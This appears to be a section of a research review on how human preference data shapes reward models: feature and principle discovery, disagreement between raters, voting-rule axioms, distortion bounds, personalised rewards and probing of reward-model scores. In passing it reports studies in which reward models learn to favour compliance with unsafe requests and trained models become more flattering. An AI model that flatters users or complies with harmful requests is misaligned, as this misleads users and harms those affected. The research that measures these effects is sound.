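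Some of the missing signal may lie in combinations of features that are hard to put into words. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used the same kind of SAE to study choices made by three language models. It produced 18 interpretable features out of 32 and predicted the choices with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.66. A neural network trained to predict the choices from embeddings of the prompts and answers reached AUCs above 0.8, but at most six of the 32 features the researchers extracted from inside it were interpretable.

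The descriptions are also less precise than they appear. With 300 test pairs, a description can pass the fidelity check with a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation in its feature. Many descriptions do better, but in the Reddit list, two features with similar descriptions have opposite effects. "Provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. The two features presumably respond to different texts, but the descriptions don't show how those texts differ. Movva and colleagues advise users to read examples across a feature's range before drawing conclusions from its name.

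Raters' own explanations offer a separate check. Some raters for Community Alignment had written down why they chose an answer, and the method never used these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the four features active in each pair and found at least one match for 60.4%, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The gap is strong evidence that the features correspond to things raters noticed. It is weaker evidence of whether raters liked or disliked those things, because the model was told to count any mention of the same topic as a match. For example, an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

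### Written principles instead of features

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to written principles, and developers train models on its judgements. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They searched for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce judgements people had already made.

The method shows a language model one pair of answers at a time, along with the rater's choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice. It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, either voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that don't help reproduce the raters' choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes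 minus incorrect votes, and the top few become the constitution.

A constitution is hard to test because language models already share many human preferences. On ordinary data, a judge without any principles agreed with raters about as often as a judge with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels in a small dataset called AlpacaEval, derived principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them. With 324 pairs for each purpose, it matched 34% and 61%. The principles carried information about the labels, but GPT-4o still got more than a third of the labels wrong when using them.

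The method can also test a single suspected bias across datasets. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with the recorded preference in 57% of the relevant pairs from Chatbot Arena and 58% of those from PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information agreed 58% of the time on PRISM but 41% on Chatbot Arena, so this preference also changes direction between datasets.

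Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features or principles from each. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features predicted choices, against 28 of the 50 principles. When they included both sets in one regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. The principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of them predicted choices in the joint regression, against four features. On the other datasets, the principles tended to be general, such as preferring creative and clear answers, and they missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. The 10% rule may have contributed to this omission, since only 8.8% of LMArena pairs contain an explicit refusal. Movva and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, but the joint regression suggests that each method finds preferences the other misses.

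A constitution is easier to read and edit than a table of coefficients, and researchers can use it directly to label new data. It also looks more like a set of reasons, which makes it easier to overinterpret. Findeis and colleagues warn that different constitutions may reproduce the same choices equally well, and that raters may not have followed any of them.

### How a correct statistic can mislead

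In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower, so they won only about a third of the time. 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, which casts some doubt on the obvious explanation that they did not care about the environment. The pairs of answers suggest a different explanation.

One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The rejected answer said sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another user, a beginner, wanted help building a website, and the rejected answer opened with the environmental impact of having one. Movva and colleagues concluded that raters were mostly rejecting advice irrelevant to the request. Such advice was common because the model had been told to write answers with diverse values, and sustainability was one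 way to make an answer different.

An average like this can even hide the opposite preference on some prompts. Suppose that 95 of every 100 pairs with the feature come from prompts unrelated to the environment, and the sustainability answer wins 30% of the time. In the other five, the user has asked about the environment, and the sustainability answer wins 80% of the time. Its overall win rate is 32.5%, close to the real figure. A reward model that learned a general penalty for sustainability would fit these labels well and would give lower scores to good answers for people who want to reduce their emissions.

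The method can't easily detect this because it embeds the answers without the prompt. Adding the prompt to the embeddings did not consistently improve predictions, but a preference that reverses for a small share of prompts would hardly affect average accuracy. Irrelevance is probably not the whole explanation. The size of the effect varied with raters' politics and country, so some raters may have been expressing a view about sustainability itself.

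The same problem arises in research on sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice and reports that the chosen answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, which looks like a preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyses Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were again somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

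None of these regressions can establish what caused a choice, because controlling for length removes one alternative explanation but leaves every unmeasured one. One remedy is to ask the person who chose. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model propose reasons for choosing each option and condensed these into a few named dimensions. After each choice, participants read what a model would infer about them and corrected it. These corrections improved predictions of later choices in experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people). The researchers also derived dimensions for language-model answers but did not test them in the experiments. Those dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14–17% in the other domains.

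### Changing the labels to test a description

A model can learn a feature even if that feature did not cause raters' choices. A developer may therefore care more about whether the feature affects the trained model than about why raters chose as they did. Movva and colleagues tested for such an effect on LMArena, using the feature that is active when one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

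In the pairs where this feature was strongest, users nearly always chose the unsafe answer. A dislike of refusals does not fully explain this, because answers that avoided sexual content also did 14 points worse, and that effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

Movva and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. Its accuracy on the safety questions was 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then sorted the pairs by the strength of the feature, swapped the chosen and rejected labels for the top pairs, and retrained the reward model. With 1,000 labels swapped, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics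 and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

This is much better evidence than a regression coefficient, because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect. It shows that researchers can use the feature to find a small set of labels that strongly influence how a reward model treats unsafe requests. Swapping a label removes the original evidence and adds equally strong evidence for the opposite choice, so part of the gain comes from 1,000 judgements that no rater made, and the experiment does not isolate how much harm the original labels did. The corrected reward model still failed on more than half of the safety questions.

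The experiment also did not include a policy, which would write its own answers rather than rank existing ones as a reward model does on a benchmark. A safer reward model should make a safer policy more likely, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did test the prediction on a trained policy, using a different dataset and a related method. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to imitate good answers, and trained an SAE on its internal activity. For Dolci, an open preference dataset, they calculated which groups of features were more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They then trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers from before and after this training.

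The features that the data favoured became more common, and the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). The audit had also found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on safety tests. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of these made up only about 0.1% of the data. One correct prediction was that the model would become more flattering when users presented speculative ideas about physics. The main comparison used prompts from Dolci and measured the outcome with the same features that had produced the predictions, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

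### How much raters differ

All the effects so far are averages over raters. Community Alignment records who made each choice, and many raters judged enough conversations to be studied individually. Movva and colleagues gave each rater a separate coefficient for each feature and assumed that each feature's coefficients are normally distributed across raters, with mean β and standard deviation τ. A large τ means that raters disagree about the feature.

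Raters disagreed most about whether prose is better than bulleted lists (β = −0.37, τ = 0.42). No other feature had a τ above 0.22. Prose was also the least popular feature overall, yet the model implies that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to lists. That percentage comes from the fitted curve rather than a count of raters, so it depends on the curve having the right shape. The ranking of features by disagreement is more reliable, because it was similar when the researchers split the raters into two halves and analysed each separately. Preferences about prose also varied with age, gender and education.

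Movva and colleagues then adjusted only this coefficient for each rater. With 16 conversations per rater, AUC on that rater's other choices improved by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed most in format gave larger gains. Restricting the adjustment to format lets a developer adapt a model to a user's preference for paragraphs without also training it to tell each user what fits their politics.

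In PRISM, where the typical participant held only six conversations, Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in the weight they gave to length, but could not estimate any one person's weights well. Information about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points. People's written comments were more informative than their general priorities. For example, length counted for less in the ratings of people whose comments had called for brevity, including comments on previous conversations.

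## Whose preferences they are: disagreement between raters

A standard reward model has no input for who made a choice, so it combines disagreeing raters' labels into a single score. Public datasets often hide the disagreement by including only one label per pair or the majority's verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets for *Diverging Preferences* (2025). In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between the two answers' scores serves as the comparison.

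The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this count, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

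### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
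| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, fabrications or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a request to imitate database software, had two valid readings. One answer was written as an introduction from a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command line ready for input. Raters disagreed over length when they compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Raters may like longer answers on average, but they often disagree about how long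 an answer to a particular question should be.

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. This figure is rough, because when three of the researchers independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6).

Reward models barely distinguish between pairs of answers that divide raters and pairs with an agreed winner. Ideally, the gap between the two answers' scores would shrink when raters are split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most of them saw a tie, and 1.34 when they held strong and opposite preferences. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label did not solve the problem.

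A language model acting as judge had the same fault. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73% of the pairs where raters agreed and 74% of those where they disagreed. Developers who replace raters with an AI grader may therefore get a confident verdict on a question that divides people.

### Differences between people and countries

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 consist mostly of everyday requests. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes harder cases. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each participant was asked to hold two conversations about their own values, two about something controversial, and two about anything they liked.

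People from different backgrounds might rate models differently because they ask about different things. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked for groups of people who had asked the same question. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the prompt was the same, but the groups were too small to measure the differences reliably.

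The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings.

To see who benefits from a choice of raters, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a small group, let it pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 US men picked models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that suited the US population slightly better on average, but its non-white members less well. No model suited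 most people. US participants chose the most popular model 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

Community Alignment began with a larger survey, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, in which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) questioned nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were designed to differ in values, mostly along two scales from research on world values. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival", which stresses economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which stresses individual autonomy.

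Most people's choices averaged out near the middle of both scales, but all five countries had substantial numbers of people in each of the four corners, so a person's country is a poor guide to their preferences. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. Nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, as did only 41% of the participants.

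This uniformity limits what developers can learn from raters. Across the models, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. They also trained models to favour each kind of value, using GPT-4o in place of raters who held it. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the original models about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the diverse answers won about 70–90% of the time.

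Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the diverse answers to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. At least ten people judged the same set of answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much raters disagree.

### Unclear questions or different values

On one view, most disagreement comes from how developers ask raters for their preferences. If a prompt is ambiguous, or raters haven't been told whether brevity matters, two raters with the same values can choose differently. The table of causes supports this view, since few of the disagreements it lists seem to be about religion or politics.

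In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Some raters may have no preference at all and answer because the task requires it. Political scientists found the same problem in opinion surveys in the 1960s, when many people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, seemed to vary at random.

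The researchers tested raters' consistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would tend to cancel out, so the inconsistency was systematic. But inconsistent raters may also hold different views from the rest, in which case removing them would remove those views along with the noise.

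The opposing view is that raters disagree because they value different things. The best evidence for it is the five-country survey, where the answers were designed to differ in values and people's choices spread across the whole range. PRISM also reports that people disagree even when they ask the same question.

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in the prompts and answers that raters saw. Values have little effect on ratings of everyday requests, whereas PRISM asked for controversial topics and Community Alignment built value differences into the answers. No single percentage can therefore describe how much disagreement is about values.

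The first position is also too strong if it means that style is a matter of instructions. An instruction to prefer short answers would make raters agree, but it would not change how much detail each rater likes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret most of the disagreement they found as individual taste. A fault in the question clearly explains the disagreement only for ambiguous prompts, which make up about a fifth of the divided pairs.

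Researchers can partly separate these causes. They can detect unstable answers by asking a rater the same question twice in different words. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, so researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question to find different readings.

### What a single score loses

Suppose 55% of raters slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other 45% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. Everyone picks their favourite, so A wins 55% of the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, above B. But B has the higher average utility across all raters, at 4.5 compared with 0.55 for A.

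A second group could produce the same labels if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked A 55% of the time. The lead would again be 0.20, even though the choice hardly matters to this group and matters a great deal to almost half of the first. A developer can't tell the two groups apart from pooled labels, however many they collect, so training treats both alike. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, an ideal policy that started with even odds would write A 88% of the time in either case.

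Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These wealthier users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but those who needed the grant lose a lot. The researchers call the missing information, here family income, "hidden context". They prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

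Calling B the better answer in the first example requires comparing one person's utility with another's, which is disputed. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out the classic argument for adding utilities, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both rank risky options consistently, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

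Strength of preference is hard to compare between people because there is no common unit for it. If someone always picks their favourite, multiplying all their utilities by ten changes none of their choices, so choices alone cannot show that one person values B ten times as much as another values A. Ratings don't solve this, because two people can use the same slider differently. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are harder to compare between people than simple rankings. Giving intensity its full weight is also risky, because a small group with extreme preferences could then decide what everyone gets.

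### Pooled comparisons as an election

A reward model fitted to many people's labels works like a voting system, although its developers may never have chosen one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model's scores rank answers by Borda count if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often and the model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

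This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would have won. A developer can therefore change the winner by adding an answer that nobody ranks first. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

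Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, judge voting systems by axioms, or conditions that a fair rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies two of these axioms to rewards that are weighted sums of features. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. The example above breaks this axiom because the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the scores don't follow it. Standard training can violate even Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher.

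*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how a reward model can reverse a preference even when there is only one rater. Suppose the rater's utility is half of an answer's first feature plus all of its second. Answer A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), so the rater ranks A first, C second and B last. The reward model's weights are limited so that their squares sum to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve A, and A's lead in both depends on the first feature, so training puts nearly all the weight on that feature. C's score then falls to about −0.01, below B's score of 0.

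Disagreement between raters can limit the model's weights in a similar way. When raters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction contradicts some of their labels, so training keeps the weights small. Comparisons between very different answers then use most of the available weight, and the model may rank two similar answers incorrectly even when all the raters prefer the same one.

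The failure can also occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. Hollender and Kraiczy build their counterexamples to fit the size of the model, so the theorems don't show that a large reward model will fail on ordinary data. They also prove that weighted-sum rewards respect unanimous preferences under certain conditions, including that the differences between compared answers are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions, though majority consistency can fail even then.

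### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss in utility. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. They assume each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities u, which lie between 0 and 1, and picks answer x over y with probability σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))). A larger k means fewer mistakes.

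As in the theory from Skalse and colleagues, raters' mistakes help because they reveal how much raters care. If k = 1 in the 55/45 example, keeping the example's larger utilities, the raters who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B would almost always pick B. A would win about 40% of comparisons, so B would get the higher score.

The correction is incomplete because the logistic curve flattens. Someone who cares a hundred times more is not a hundred times further from an even split. With k = 5, imagine that 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then comes out even. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025, against 0.0098 for each of the others, but if each person gives one label, no method can pick it out. Gölz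 and colleagues prove that with many possible answers, the distortion of any method is at least

(k / 2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

which is about 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10.

Nash learning from human feedback meets this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy that satisfies the constraint on KL divergence. When k is large, reinforcement learning on a Bradley–Terry reward has at least about twice the distortion, even without the KL constraint. With the constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in k.

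The exponential case arises when raters mostly compare answers with one that the policy can hardly ever write. Suppose the starting model writes a and b but almost never c, while most comparisons are between c and either a or b. The scores then reflect how well a and b do against c. A tiny minority that strongly prefers b can lift b's score above a's, and the policy switches to b even though a is far better on average.

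*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. If the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's own, reinforcement learning with clipped rewards has the lowest possible distortion, up to a constant factor. Otherwise the loss grows with the mismatch, but the paper's plain-language summary calls it "relatively moderate" unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers therefore have good reason to collect comparisons of their own model's answers rather than reuse an old dataset. All these results concern worst cases, and a real group of raters may lose much less.

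### Scores that include a spread

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each answer. In one version of the method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an answer has an average value r and a spread s, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

N((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where N(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For the 55/45 pair, the fraction has to equal 0.13. A small gap with a small spread achieves this, and so does a large gap with a large spread, so this pair alone can't show whether raters are divided or indifferent. Other pairs may help. If B often beats excellent answers and often loses to poor ones, its spread must be large.

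Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward model was not told which criterion applied to each pair. The text of the answers accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in value when the researchers trained on the helpfulness pairs alone, 77% for the harmlessness pairs alone and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture let the researchers detect the conflict between the two criteria without any labels for it.

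They then used the spread to make the reward model cautious, by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious model. Without the cautious scoring, the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1%. The cautious model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points lower than the standard model's. The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect a clash of values. The researchers also didn't train a policy on these scores.

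Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved the method by training on several raters' labels for each pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well it separated pairs that strongly divided raters from pairs they agreed on. On MultiPref, a standard reward model scored 0.46 and theirs scored 0.62, and the two models predicted choices equally accurately. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the full distribution of scores reached 0.65, against 0.48 for the standard model. Despite these gains, the models still miss many divided pairs. A developer who finds such a pair also has to decide what to do with it, such as dropping it from training or teaching the policy to ask what the user wants.

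### A reward for each rater

If each person in the 55/45 example received their favourite answer, average utility would be 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.05. This is better than giving everyone B, even without comparing the two groups' utilities. Personalised reward models aim for this result, but they need some information about each person.

Such data is scarce. In the experiments of *One Adapts to Any* (2026), 1,287 PRISM participants contributed about six conversations each. The other dataset, of Reddit summaries, had about 3,750 labelled pairs per person, but from only 40 people.

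A reward model that ignores differences between individuals provides a baseline. In *PEBS* (2026), one trained on pooled PRISM labels predicted 64.0% of the choices of people outside its training data. Personalisation has improved on such results by a few points. On data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an average gain over the best earlier personalised method of 2.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.0% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Borrowing scoring schemes from similar users added another 3.0%. Chen and colleagues measured a far smaller benefit on PRISM.

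Larger models were not reliably more accurate on the tests in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% in every domain. Near-perfect accuracy was possible with ideal information about the user, so the limit is what models can work out about a person.

One way to need less data is to split preferences into shared components. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn a set of features from all raters together and then only a few weights for each person. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the reward for person h is

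r_h(x, y) = w_h1 · φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 · φ₂(x, y) + …,

where the features φ are the same for everyone and the weights w belong to one person. Suppose φ₁ measures detail and φ₂ measures warmth, and that one answer has values (2, 0) and another (0, 1). Someone with weights (1, 1) scores them 2 and 1. Someone with weights (0.2, 1) scores them 0.4 and 1, and prefers the second. To serve a new user, the developer has to estimate two numbers rather than a whole reward model.

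The method learns the features from choices alone, so raters don't have to name their criteria, but researchers have to work out what each feature means. Barreto and colleagues also prove that the error depends on the number of raters as well as the number of labels, so collecting more labels from the same few people doesn't replace recruiting new ones. In their experiments, the method's advantage over a single shared reward grew with the number of raters and with how much they differed.

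Serving each person's preferences is not always good for that person or for others. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted models to seem more human, despite evidence that this can be harmful, and others who wanted an "anti-woke" model that would argue with them. A model that learns such preferences may reinforce a user's biases, and this becomes more likely as it predicts the user's preferences more accurately. When users' preferences are modelled with shared components, a developer can partly guard against this by letting only some of the weights vary between users. Movva and colleagues, for example, personalised only the preference for prose or lists. The safeguard works only if the developer knows what each component measures, since one that appears to measure tone might also reflect political content.

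### Choosing a rule for whose view counts

Many answers, including most decisions about safety, have to be the same for everyone. A developer can at least choose the voting rule for these deliberately. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) constructs rewards that satisfy Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and two further axioms. The method turns the required rankings into constraints. Where majority preferences form a cycle, it removes some of these constraints but keeps every unanimous preference. It requires the number of raters who prefer each answer in a pair, so a dataset with one label per pair is not enough.

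In the 55/45 example, a rule that follows the majority has to pick A. Nash learning without a limit on KL divergence also has to pick A, because A wins more than half of the comparisons. Neither rule uses information about how strongly people feel. A developer who wants B to win has to collect that information and decide how far to trust it, since raters who know that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate.

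The highest average reward is hard to reach even when developers agree to aim for it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO does not maximise average reward across different types of user. Its approximate remedy requires a second label from the same person for each preference pair. An exact remedy requires a label from every type of user on every pair and can learn only from pairs where all types agree, so it would have to discard the pair of A and B.

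A good average can also hide a group that does badly, as PRISM's non-white participants did when white participants chose the model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about Nash learning, whose guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. The paper seeks the same guarantee for every group on a list fixed in advance, though someone still has to choose the groups. Its method uses information a chatbot already has about a user, such as saved instructions and memory. Kirk and colleagues recommend disclosing individual disagreements before combining them, which would let outsiders check how a different rule or group of raters would have changed the result.

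## Testing reward models by the scores they give

Training turns raters' choices into a reward model, whichever raters and voting rule the developer uses. Anyone with a copy of the model can submit answers and read the scores, without access to the preference pairs or knowledge of the network's internals. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt would fit the preference data equally well. Researchers therefore usually keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer.

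### Every possible one-word answer

Researchers can score every possible token with a reward model, though not every possible paragraph. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word, part of a word or a symbol. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran an exhaustive token search on ten open reward models, scoring every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2.

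One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data but started from different base models. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to spellings of "love", followed by words such as "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, followed closely by "imagination", "opportunity" and "discovery". Their lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave them to slurs, "Hitler" and words for rape and murder, while the Llama-based model gave most of them to fragments of computer code.

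When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead, the ranking did not simply reverse. Code fragments scored badly under both prompts, and a few tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both. This is partly appropriate, because the reward model scores the answer rather than the thing it names, and a code fragment is a bad answer to either question.

The framing also changed which words the scores separated most sharply. In eight of the ten models, scores under the "greatest" prompt separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than they separated degrees of negativity. Under the "worst" prompt, five models showed the opposite. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers from terrible ones. They did not test this by training a model on judgements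 of which answer is worse.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which explains much of the result for the first two prompts. With sentiment held constant, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers suspect that it carries over from the base model, which learned to predict common words. If so, a word's frequency would affect an ideal policy twice, once through the starting model's probabilities and once through the reward.

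Words for groups of people received some of the lowest scores. "Homosexuals" came second from last in the Llama-based model's vocabulary, and "blacks" was near the bottom for the Gemma-based one. Some of these nouns are dated or offensive, which may explain their low scores, but neutral terms also scored low. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website whose users have made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,300 entries, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

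Some difference is expected, because EloEverything's users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures that the models did not. But "Human sexual activity" fell almost as far, from 45th to 5,913th, which suggests a common cause. Christian and colleagues propose that both kinds of term often appear in unsafe answers that raters rejected, and that the models learned to penalise the words themselves. They could not check this because developers document their training data poorly.

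### Values inherited from the base model

A contrast between "love" and "freedom" in two models could be a coincidence. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern across the same ten models with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used psychologists' lists of words for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, such as "love" and "family".

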